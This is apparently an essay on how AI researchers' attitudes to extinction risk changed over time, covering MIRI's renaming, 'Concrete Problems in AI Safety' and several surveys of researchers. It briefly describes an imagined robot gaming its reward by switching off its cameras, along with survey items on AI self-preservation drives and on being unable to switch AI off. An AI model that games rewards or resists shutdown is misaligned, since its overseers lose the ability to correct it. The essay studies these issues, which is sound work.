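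The panel thus treated the worry about control and Kurzweil's hopes as two versions of the same mistake. The worry seems to have suffered by association, because Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments for the danger don't depend on Kurzweil's curves or on films. But the panellists had also reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, so they weren't judging by the label alone. Another reason for their calm was the pace of progress, which Horvitz and Selman report that AI scientists openly found somewhat disappointing. The panellists also agreed that it would be worth studying how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems, which describes much AI safety research today.

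Muehlhauser, who was running the Singularity Institute in 2012, said that a potential supporter had sent the institute's short summary to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher saw the word "singularity" and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves, apparently without reading the summary, which said nothing about accelerating change. Muehlhauser wondered how many capable people the institute was losing this way, and asked LessWrong's readers whether it should change its name.

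The readers mostly added more anecdotes. One knew a distinguished academic who had dismissed the institute because of its name. Another suggested that the AI researcher might have skimmed the summary after all, since its first paragraph described AI snowballing beyond some threshold, which a hurried reader could mistake for Kurzweil's idea. A third asked whether anyone had rigorous evidence that the institute needed such an expensive and risky change. One critic thought the institute's associates did more damage than its name, since two of its advisers were trying to build AGI while the institute warned that this was dangerous.

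The word "singularity" also attracted people. In *Diary of a Doomer* (2026), David Krueger, now a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that as a new undergraduate in 2007 he met an admirer of Kurzweil's transhumanism. The admirer convinced him that the creation of AI would be the most important event in human history. Krueger later spent more than a decade pressing other AI researchers to take the risk of extinction seriously.

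### The sale of the name

By 2012 the institute shared the word "Singularity" with Singularity University, which Kurzweil had helped to found in 2008 to teach people about new technologies. According to *The Singularity Wars*, which a supporter of the institute wrote soon after the change of name, the two organisations had almost nothing else in common. But Kurzweil had also helped to launch the institute's Singularity Summit and appeared on its board for several years, although Muehlhauser concluded from the minutes that Kurzweil hadn't known about the board seat for most of that time. A LessWrong commenter reported that academics often could not tell the institute from the university, and that some regarded the university, which charged $25,000 for a two-month course, as a scam.

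In December 2012 the university bought the Summit and, according to the timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), the institute's brand. When MIRI announced its new name in early 2013, it said it had agreed to the change as part of the sale, to stop people confusing it with the university. So the institute didn't drop the label purely to win over researchers. Muehlhauser had been considering a new name, but wrote in 2012 that the institute almost certainly wouldn't adopt one within the next year.

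The agreement makes it hard to use the episode as evidence about motives, but a name change that a buyer insists on may be a better test of the effect than one made because an organisation's reputation is already improving. The effect is hard to measure mainly because so much else changed at the same time. The institute gave up its annual conference, where speakers talked about whatever futuristic subject interested them. It also handed its work on rationality training to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and decided to concentrate on technical research. If AI researchers thought better of MIRI afterwards, any of these changes could have been the reason.

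When MIRI asked researchers about possible names, they said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and warned that an organisation's activities can change over time. That objection would apply to names that announce a cause, including the Center for AI Safety, the most popular suggestion among LessWrong's readers. But Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, co-founded an organisation with that name in 2022, and within a year it had published a statement on extinction that hundreds of AI researchers signed.

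"Artificial intelligence" was also an awkward phrase in the old name, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to *The Singularity Wars*, software companies had avoided the phrase since the early 1990s, when the field fell out of favour after a period of overblown promises. The field kept its name, and the phrase has since lost its stigma because the technology began to work.

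MIRI's new name did not settle doubts about its research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI despite "strong reservations", after reviewing five of the papers and results that MIRI considered its best. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), its technical advisers thought MIRI's main line of work had limited potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research. They also thought it unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. In 2017 Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years, but its staff recalled in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) that they had found the technical quality of the work hard to evaluate. Open Philanthropy belonged to the effective altruism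 movement and was already worried about AI, so the word "singularity" was hardly the reason for its reservations.

### Russell, Puerto Rico and "Concrete Problems"

Some of the field's leaders were among the next people to raise the subject with AI researchers. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, began speaking publicly about the risk in 2013, and the following year he wrote an article about it with several physicists, including Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out a few months later. Krueger recalls that press coverage of the book annoyed nearly all AI researchers, but he thinks it also forced them to discuss the subject, because they felt they had to defend themselves in public.

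In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded the year before, brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers in Puerto Rico. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific committee that included Russell, DeepMind's three founders, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical panel six years earlier. The organisers admitted no journalists and barred anyone from sharing a speaker's remarks without permission.

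The meeting still included futurists. Yudkowsky was on a panel called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" with Vernor Vinge, the novelist who had popularised the idea of a technological singularity. Robin Hanson, once a regular on the Extropians list, joined a panel on economics. Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, also attended. If the meeting made AI risk more respectable, it did so by bringing in well-known scientists alongside the futurists, rather than by keeping the futurists out.

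The distancing was in the wording of the letter that followed, which is reproduced in full in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The letter calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and does not mention extinction, superintelligence or a singularity. Its most pointed sentence is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". A longer document attached to the letter did discuss the intelligence explosion and cite MIRI. Krueger, then a master's student, told his research group at the time that this document lacked urgency, and that this was probably "a deliberate move to gain wider support".

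More than 70 people had signed the text when CSER published it, and about 8,600 had by mid-2016, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known figures in deep learning. But GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by Open Philanthropy staff, says it is unclear whether the signers thought they were endorsing research on loss of control.

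Bengio's behaviour suggests that the doubt was reasonable. He was one of Krueger's supervisors in Montreal, and Krueger remembers him saying that people worried about such things because they "read too much science fiction". Around the time of the letter, Bengio sent the group a radio interview in which he played down the danger, and an article criticising the letter. The letter's wording made it easy to agree that AI should be beneficial while thinking that fear of extinction was silly.

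The meeting also brought a $10 million gift from Elon Musk to the Future of Life Institute for research. GiveWell reports that more than 300 teams and individuals applied for funding, asking for nearly $100 million in total. The first round had about $6 million to give, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant*. The applications show that many researchers were willing to be associated with the subject, at least when funding was available.

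A year and a half later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave machine learning researchers a version of the subject in their own terms. The six researchers worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design, and they illustrated five kinds of problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

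| Problem | What could go wrong with the robot |
|---|---|
| Side effects | It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster. |
| Reward hacking | Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its cameras. |
| Scalable oversight | It has to learn which stray objects people want to keep, but it can't ask about every one. |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. |
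| Distributional shift | It uses habits it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous. |

Reward hacking is an example of this translation. Earlier writers had worried that a superintelligent machine might pursue a badly specified goal at humanity's expense. The cleaning robot also pursues a badly specified goal, but a graduate student could simulate a simple version of it and run experiments. Amodei and colleagues wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents usefully, and that invoking them could lead to needless speculation.

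"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) listed MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute under the heading "Futurist Community" in its review of related work. It noted that neither group had focused much on modern machine learning, and contrasted this with its own interest in practical experiments. MIRI had dropped the word "singularity" from its name three years earlier, but even researchers who shared many of its concerns still classed it with the futurists.

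The distancing was limited to wording and method. A grant from the Future of Life Institute had supported Paul Christiano, one of the six, and he and Jacob Steinhardt, another of the six, had attended the Puerto Rico conference. The acknowledgements thank several prominent effective altruists. The paper also acknowledges that MIRI had already studied some of the same problems in a more philosophical way. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits the paper with turning the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical research agenda. The idea gained a place in machine learning while its earlier promoters stayed outside the field, much as psychologists once kept some of Gall's ideas but rejected the phrenologists.

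### Politeness without agreement

When Krueger arrived in Montreal in 2013, he thought the experts might have good reasons for not worrying, might be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or might not have thought much about it. Most of them turned out not to have thought much about it. Over drinks, a colleague asked what would happen after superhuman AI, and he answered that it would "eat the earth". Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. His complaint about the research priorities document later set off a thread of 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio. He writes that in those years almost everyone he spoke to about the danger openly mocked him.

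By 2016 the mockery had mostly given way to politeness. Krueger says "Concrete Problems" and the first AI safety workshop at a leading machine learning conference gave the subject some legitimacy. But he found the politeness strange. When he told people at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision or another specialty. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult whose beliefs they would rather not hear about.

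AI safety kept growing as a specialism. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) reports that most top researchers already used the name "AI safety" instead of the earlier "Friendly AI" or "machine ethics", and that the field, once dismissed as science fiction or pseudoscience, was becoming mainstream. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) notes that safety workshops were by then a regular part of the major AI conferences. Eight years after MIRI changed its name, that paper still describes long-standing concern about a "technological singularity" as one of the field's motives.

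Researchers were slower to accept the field's central claim, that AI might kill everyone. Krueger told Canada's Parliament that for most of his career the risk of extinction was taboo, and that researchers feared raising it would harm their careers. Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside wrote in 2022 that even "safety" and "value alignment" were generally toxic words among machine learning researchers. "Safety" was becoming more acceptable because researchers connected it with reliability and defences against malicious inputs, but they often derided talk of superintelligence as unserious. Hendrycks and Woodside based this mainly on Hendrycks's experience, and a reader objected that a 2016 survey of AI researchers had found more favourable views. They replied that researchers can agree that a problem is important without thinking that anyone should work on it now.

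Researchers' dismissal of Russell is harder to explain by association with transhumanists. He was a Berkeley professor who had co-written the textbook many AI researchers learned from. Yet Krueger recalls that people in deep learning wrote him off as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", which relied on hand-written rules and logic. They may sincerely have thought that an expert on older methods had little to teach them about neural networks. Or they may have found his claim implausible and would have looked for a reason to discount anyone who made it. In either case, Russell had excellent academic credentials and no singularitarian label, and he still couldn't persuade them.

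### Progress in AI as a rival explanation

Researchers might have come to take AI risk more seriously because AI improved. In the autumn of 2012, a neural network from Hinton's group in Toronto won the leading image recognition contest by a wide margin, which started the boom in deep learning. MIRI sold the Summit and its old name that December, so it is difficult to separate any effect of the new name on researchers' attitudes from the effect of progress in AI.

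Bart Selman had co-chaired the AAAI panel in 2009, so he was unusually well placed to judge. In Puerto Rico six years later, he explained why a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds since. The main reason in his slides (Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*) is that machine perception was starting to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed methods for reasoning and planning on the assumption that a machine would somehow receive information about its surroundings. Now that it could, all of those methods might become useful at once. His other reasons include more computing power, more data and heavy commercial investment, but none of them involves names or movements.

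Selman's slides do leave open the possibility that the association mattered. He recalls that in 2009 the warnings "came from outside AI" and that panellists thought them too alarmist, so the source of the warnings may have mattered as well as their content. He also lists "Friendly AI by design" as a promising direction, with Russell's name beside it. The phrase "Friendly AI" came from Yudkowsky's institute. By 2015, a computer scientist could apparently use it in front of other computer scientists, especially with a professor's name attached.

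Krueger gives most of the credit for the next change to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He says other researchers saw from these models that problems safety researchers had discussed for more than a decade were real and practical. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, describes a similar change in his own views. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, he recalls a dinner that OpenAI held to discuss GPT-2, an early language model. He went as Google's representative because he wanted to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no damage, but he now thinks he was "right for the wrong reasons", since the model was too incompetent to hurt anyone. The people who warned that later tools could do harm had the better argument.

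Hinton and Bengio changed their positions in 2023, and both said it was because of what the machines could do. Hinton left Google that May and told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer did. In July Bengio told a US Senate committee that systems such as ChatGPT had surprised him and others. He said many leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades.

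Bengio's case comes closest to a controlled comparison. By 2015 he had heard the argument in detail from a student in his own laboratory and had written 11 emails about it. The student was a deep learning researcher like him, so a futurist's bad reputation can't have been the only reason he rejected the argument. He accepted it eight years later, after the technology had changed. But Krueger recalls that well before ChatGPT, Bengio had moved from calling the worry nonsense to calling it a valid concern that a few people should study. Years of argument and the subject's growing respectability may have led to that earlier shift.

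A few weeks after Hinton left Google, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that Krueger had initiated. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other AI researchers signed it, although its wording was far more extreme than that of the 2015 letter or "Concrete Problems". This suggests that mild language was not the main thing that had won researchers over. But the statement avoided the word "singularity", and its signers saw distinguished names next to their own, so reputation may still have had a smaller effect.

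Progress in AI did not persuade everyone. LeCun had also signed the 2015 letter and saw the same systems as Hinton and Bengio, but he continued to dismiss the danger. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Krueger was still asking in *Facing ai extinction* (2023) why so many AI researchers played down the risk.

In principle, progress shouldn't have mattered so much, because a machine that people can't control would be just as dangerous in fifty years as in five. Russell says the argument for concern "isn't about imminence", according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a post about an article for *MIT Technology Review*. But researchers have to decide what to work on this year, and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, points out in the same post that people across the AI world came to expect AGI much sooner in the years after ChatGPT. That gave them a reason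 to look again at arguments they had set aside. *Safety without alignment* (2023) similarly credits ChatGPT with lifting AI safety from a speculative issue that few researchers cared about to the level of concerns such as global warming.

On this evidence, AI progress explains most of the change in leading researchers' beliefs about the danger. Dropping the singularity label may have kept some people from mistaking MIRI for part of Kurzweil's project, but nobody has identified a researcher who says the new name changed their mind. Recasting safety concerns as machine learning problems probably did more, because it let people work on safety for years without defending a view about superintelligence. Some of them, including Christiano and Amodei, helped develop the method of training models on human feedback that was later used in ChatGPT. When the field's interest in safety grew, other researchers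 already knew their work. It is impossible to say how much smaller that interest would have been without them.

### Researchers who mostly publish for each other

Some of the distance between safety researchers and academics is unrelated to Kurzweil. Many safety researchers publish on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, instead of in journals or at conferences. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* examines how this has affected their standing. It describes rationalist and effective altruist circles, which mostly favour caution, so its evidence is only indirectly relevant to techno-optimist associations.

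The simplest problem is that other researchers don't see the work. In 2023, Krueger listed the three reasons safety researchers outside universities usually gave when he asked why they didn't submit to machine learning conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Hostile reviewers were not among the reasons. A computer scientist who reads only conference papers would have missed their work even if she had no prejudice against its source.

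Insularity also affects the quality of the work, or at least outsiders' opinion of it. According to Transformer, researchers who study language processing have expressed frustration with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. They say the newcomers don't engage properly with mainstream academic venues and so tend to rediscover existing methods. If so, the academics' low opinion is a judgement about scholarship, and changing a name or leaving a movement would not improve it, though submitting papers to the academics' own conferences might.

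Safety researchers have reasons for working this way. Peer review in computer science is slow, and overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to chatbots. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Forum discussions are quick, detailed and public. "Concrete Problems" itself circulated as a preprint, and researchers took it up without needing a journal's approval, though they did recognise its methods and its writers' employers.

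Insularity and association are hard to separate completely. LessWrong carries posts on transhumanism alongside its technical work on alignment and, according to Transformer, has also hosted posts on "techno-eugenics". An academic who follows a link to an alignment argument may find both kinds of material on the same page. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares academics' former suspicion of the field to how you feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". That remark could refer to the beliefs, the closed social circle or the eagerness of the recruiters. Publishing the same argument at a conference would both remove the link to the forum and reach new readers, so nobody could tell afterwards which change had helped.

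Academic interest has grown anyway, without the field leaving LessWrong or finding new funders. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" with no shortage of students, and applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

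## What do surveys of AI researchers show?

Hinton, Bengio and Krueger are unusual, and what changed their minds may not have persuaded the thousands of researchers who publish a paper or two a year and never speak to a journalist. Surveys reach some of those researchers, but the main surveys were not designed to measure how an association with transhumanism or effective altruism affects the field's reputation, so they provide only indirect evidence on that question.

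### The AI Impacts series

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley with ties to the AI safety community. In 2016 and 2022 it sent surveys to people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and in 2023 it added four more venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the three waves.

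| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | about 17% | 15% |
| Want society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of beating people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

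AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. One was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. AI Impacts defined safety research broadly, as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than making systems more capable.

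AI Impacts asked most questions to only a random subset of respondents, so just 167 people answered the one about safety research in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023. Even with samples this small, chance probably doesn't explain the rise from 49% to 68%. The later rise, from 68% to 70%, could easily be chance.

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group ran a fourth wave in 2024, but it had not published the results by October 2025.

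### More support, but no more fear

AI researchers' median estimate of the danger stayed at 5%, while the share who wanted more safety research rose by about 20 percentage points. If researchers used to discount the danger because futurists were the ones warning about it, and the field's new language put an end to that, their estimates should have risen too. Safety research seems to have gained approval without convincing many more researchers of the danger, which is roughly what one would expect if "Concrete Problems" let people support the work without accepting anyone's picture of superintelligence.

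But 5% was already a substantial figure. Krueger remembers open mockery in the years just before the 2016 survey, yet the typical respondent that year privately gave a 5% chance to something like human extinction. Perhaps many researchers took the danger seriously enough to report it in a survey but didn't think it was respectable enough to discuss with colleagues. If so, the field's bad reputation was affecting what they were willing to support more than what they believed, and an improvement in that reputation would produce the pattern in the table.

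The 5% median may also be less informative than it appears. 5% is an easy answer to give for something that seems unlikely, and a median can stay at a round number while the answers around it change. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Other teams have found less concern. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers with a median of 2%, and a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers in which 36% thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century.

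Growing support for safety research can be explained without appealing to safety researchers' reputation. Between 2016 and 2022, AI researchers' median estimate of the probability of an extremely good outcome fell by half, and people who become less hopeful about a technology have a reason to want more work on its risks, whoever recommends that work.

The timing of the surveys also limits what they can show about distancing. MIRI gave up the word "singularity" three years before the first survey, so there is no earlier figure to compare. Support for safety research rose between 2016 and 2022 even though the field's financial ties to effective altruism grew closer. AI Impacts finished its 2022 survey about three months before Bankman-Fried's company collapsed and ran the next one eleven months after the collapse. Support didn't drop between those two surveys, as it should have if the scandal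 had badly damaged safety research's reputation among AI researchers. But ChatGPT came out in the same month as the collapse, so a gain in support from ChatGPT could have hidden a loss from the scandal.

### What researchers think of the worriers

Two other questions in the series bear more directly on reputation. One stated the argument for an intelligence explosion in plain words: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The question attributed this argument to "some people" and did not mention a singularity. In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was that the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. In 2009 the AAAI panel had been sceptical of an intelligence explosion and had discussed it together with Kurzweil's utopia. The comparison is loose because the panel was a small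 group of senior scientists in a different decade, but AI researchers are evidently willing to consider an argument that futurists developed when it is presented without anyone's name attached.

Respondents gave a median chance of only 10% that AI would become vastly better than people in every profession within two years of matching them at every task, and a median chance of 60% that it would do so within thirty years.

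AI Impacts also asked to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research. In 2023, 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", compared with 59% the year before. A majority therefore attributed much of the concern to misunderstanding, even though most researchers also wanted more safety research. The question didn't specify whose concerns it meant. Respondents may have been thinking of the general public, as Grace and colleagues suggest. If they meant safety researchers, this would be the clearest sign of a credibility problem in the survey series.

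Support for safety research does not imply hostility to fast progress either. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of respondents said that slower progress than at present over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% chose faster progress. Safety researchers who shunned everyone hoping for rapid advances would exclude a large part of their audience.

Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. This figure is hard to compare with the 35%, because favouring a policy is different from saying which speed would make you feel hopeful.

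In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls on the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They included John Schulman, one of the six researchers who wrote "Concrete Problems". A petition can't show what share of employees agree with it, but this one begins with the hope that AI will "help create a dramatically better future", so its signers evidently didn't think they had to give up that hope to ask for caution.

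### Who answers the questionnaires

About six in seven people invited to take the 2023 survey did not respond. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have bothered to open it. This concern is fair, because if only half of the people who didn't respond want more safety research, the figure for the whole field is about 53%, rather than the 70% found among respondents.

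AI Impacts gives several reasons to think the bias is much smaller than that. It described the topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so the questions about extinction did not drive many away. Only 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could have been committed safety researchers. People who had hardly thought about the subject gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else.

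These points support the 5% figure more than the 70% figure, because AI Impacts didn't report the same check for the question about priorities. The rise since 2016 is more reliable than either figure, because a bias that stayed about the same in each wave would largely cancel out. A panel that surveys the same people repeatedly would be more reliable still. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it again asked AI experts a question about AI's effect on society that it had first asked in 2025.

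### Field's two clusters

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed far fewer people than AI Impacts did but asked them much more about the reasons for their views on risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 replies (about 10%). Two-thirds of those who gave their occupation were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

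The result that people quote is that 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the paper's own table has 77%). Agreement with other statements was more mixed:

| Statement | Agree |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
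| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

If 77% think researchers should be concerned and 43% think the risks are overstated, at least about a fifth of the sample must think both. The two views are compatible, just as an engineer can believe that colleagues should care about bridges collapsing and that newspapers exaggerate how often it happens. This overlap means that agreeing researchers should be concerned is more a measure of accepting a professional duty than of alarm.

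Field sorts the answers into two outlooks. People in the first group see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems won't have their own goals, that people can switch them off, and that the risks are overstated, and they want AGI sooner. People in the second group see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and want more caution. The evidence for two groups is that the answers correlate, but they could also correlate if views varied along a single scale, with most people near the middle. The averages for academics fit a single scale fairly well, since they are close to the midpoint on most of these statements.

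Less concerned respondents also knew less about safety research. Field asked about four of its terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew this term at least fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The better people knew it, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight", the supervision problem from "Concrete Problems", 15% thought that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

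Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be between −0.05 and −0.40. Only about 25 people knew each of the two terms well, and some of them were the safety researchers, whose job involves both knowing the vocabulary and worrying about the risks. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

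The much larger AI Impacts sample gives another reason to doubt that low concern comes mainly from ignorance. People who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5%, and people who had thought a lot about them gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. If ignorance were the main cause, the gap should have been bigger, although having thought about a topic isn't the same as knowing its technical terms.

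### Why so few researchers know the terms

If the unfamiliarity does matter, one possible cause is stigma. Researchers may see that an idea comes from LessWrong or the old Singularity Institute and skip it, like the reader with the 2% estimate. Another possible cause is that nobody can keep up with every specialty.

Field's figures allow a rough comparison of the two, because the terms in the survey have different origins. "Coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, comes from a 2004 paper Yudkowsky wrote for the Singularity Institute. Instrumental convergence comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and from Bostrom. Scalable oversight comes from "Concrete Problems", and so from mainstream machine learning. Field also asked about ordinary machine learning terms, which no futurist movement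 has claimed.

| Term | Had at most heard of it |
|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (ordinary machine learning) | 43% |
| Markov random fields (ordinary machine learning) | 41% |
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |

Yudkowsky's term, which has the most futurist origin, is the least known, as the stigma explanation predicts. But it would probably have come last anyway, because Field chose terms ranging from widely known to highly specialised and put it at the specialised end. Scalable oversight and instrumental convergence are a fairer comparison, since Field graded them as equally specialised. They differ by five percentage points, which is well within chance for a sample of this size, so a mainstream origin has apparently done little to make scalable oversight better known. Around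 two in five respondents also hardly knew two standard machine learning ideas, which futurist stigma can't explain.

Specialisation therefore explains most of the pattern. Publishing on forums, which other researchers don't read, probably explains some of the rest. Stigma may add to both, but these figures suggest it is far too weak for a change of name or membership to increase researchers' knowledge of the field by much.

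One of Field's respondents mentioned the techno-optimist Ray Kurzweil by name. Asked what was wrong with a passage they had just read, this person wrote that its reasoning "smells strongly of the same bullshit thinking that Kurzweil used in his books". They were objecting to predicting human-level AI by extending a trend in computing power. Another respondent made the same objection without mentioning Kurzweil. So at least one researcher still makes the old association with techno-optimists, but they made it because the argument resembled Kurzweil's, and institutional distance would not have removed that resemblance.

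### Whose writing persuades them

The passage came from a small experiment in Field's survey. Participants rated their beliefs before and after reading one of four texts, chosen at random. The texts were a piece by Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI that did not discuss extinction.

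Concern rose slightly, but Field found no statistically significant effect of any text. Readers found Russell's the most convincing. We can't tell whether Russell's standing explains this, because the text also differed from the others in its arguments and tone. The groups were also very small, at about 22 people per text, because only 87 people got past this stage.

Field reports that Vael Gates, who interviewed around 100 AI experts in 2022, had found a similar preference. Machine learning researchers prefer material aimed at a machine learning audience, which tends to be more technical, less philosophical and written by other machine learning researchers. This fits the success of "Concrete Problems". Because the technical material was usually written by machine learning researchers, the finding leaves open whether readers were responding to the content or to the writer's profession. A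 philosopher could win the same readers by running experiments if the content matters most, but would need a machine learning researcher as a co-author if the profession does.

### Communities that seldom work together

The effects of association might also show up in who works with whom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, covers 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Ethics researchers study present harms such as bias and unfair decisions, and they include some of the best-known critics of the safety field's origins, such as Gebru. If association with futurist movements keeps people away from safety research, the effect should be strongest among ethics researchers.

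Roytburg and Miller used keywords to classify papers as safety, ethics or mixed, classified authors by their papers, and then traced who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined two people of the same class. Within five links, a safety researcher could reach 16.9% of the ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% in the same network with the labels shuffled at random.

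The separation is real, but other results in the analysis suggest it is milder than the 83% figure implies. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had published work that mixed the two subjects. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the communities, with 1% of authors lying on 58% of the shortest paths between them. That figure was still 53% when the labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration arises because a few researchers have a great many co-authors.

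Co-authorship data can't show why researchers don't work together. Two researchers may never write together because one distrusts the other's friends, or because their methods differ, as when one proves theorems and the other interviews welfare claimants. Roytburg and Miller attribute the split to substantive disagreements. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is harming now, and safety researchers find some of the ethicists' recommendations too vague to build into a system. Roytburg and Miller didn't look at citations, so an ethics researcher who uses safety papers but never co-writes with safety researchers would count as separate.

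In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue more directly that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and may create resistance to safety measures among people who reject the predictions of catastrophe. They connect that framing to rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and say the connection particularly concerns researchers who build AI systems but don't share those views.

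Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which includes the classic question of whether a system will let people correct it. This is good evidence that much of what is called safety research has nothing to do with extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also suggest that talk of extinction could keep people away from the field, but their review doesn't show that it has. Their search somewhat favoured their conclusion, because they looked for the words "safe", "robust" and "align" in indexed publications and left out the forums where people discuss existential risk most.

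The review helps interpret the AI Impacts figures. If ordinary machine learning researchers associate "safety research" with noisy data and malicious inputs, some of the 70% who want more of it may not have had Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's concerns in mind.

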